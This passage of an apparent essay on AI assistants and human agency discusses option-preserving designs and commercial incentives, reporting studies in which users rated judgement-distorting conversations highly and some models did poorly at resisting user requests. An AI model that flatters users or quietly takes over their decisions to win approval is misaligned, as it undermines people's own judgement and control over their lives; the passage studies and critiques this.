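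Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote well-being, and suggest checking an AI's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This excludes trivial goals, such as choosing a toothpaste, but it requires a view about what is good for people. Heitzig and Potham try to include every goal a person might have, but the system's builder must still decide how finely to divide the possibilities. If the builder counts life abroad as 100 separate cities and life at home as one outcome, the AI will do much more to preserve the option of living abroad.

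Perfect neutrality is therefore impossible, but some approaches take sides much less than others. An AI that leaves Ana free to emigrate or stay assumes that the choice of country matters, while one that moves her abroad also decides which country is better. She could reduce how much the AI has to assume by telling it which choices she wants to keep open and updating the list as she gets older.

### Products that depend on approval

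Companies have a commercial reason to build assistants that decide for people. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgement. A company that trains on such ratings or competes for users may lose customers if its assistant asks questions and seeks confirmation. Sturgeon and colleagues also see a tension between supporting agency and training models to follow instructions. In their results, xAI's models did worst on the two behaviours that most require resisting the user's requests.

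The coding study by Ellis and colleagues is an encouraging exception, because programmers preferred the assistant that stopped and let them decide. But they had to fix any wrong guess within minutes, so they had an immediate reason to like an assistant that guessed less. Someone who lets an AI choose her career may not find out what was wrong with the choice until years after she has rated the conversation.

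Developers could ask users for a second rating after six months, and ask whether they would have preferred to make more of the decision themselves. They would have to contact a random sample of users, since otherwise only those with regrets might reply. These ratings would be slower and more expensive to collect than a thumbs-up, and a company would have to be willing to act on them even when they were higher for an assistant that people had liked less at the time.
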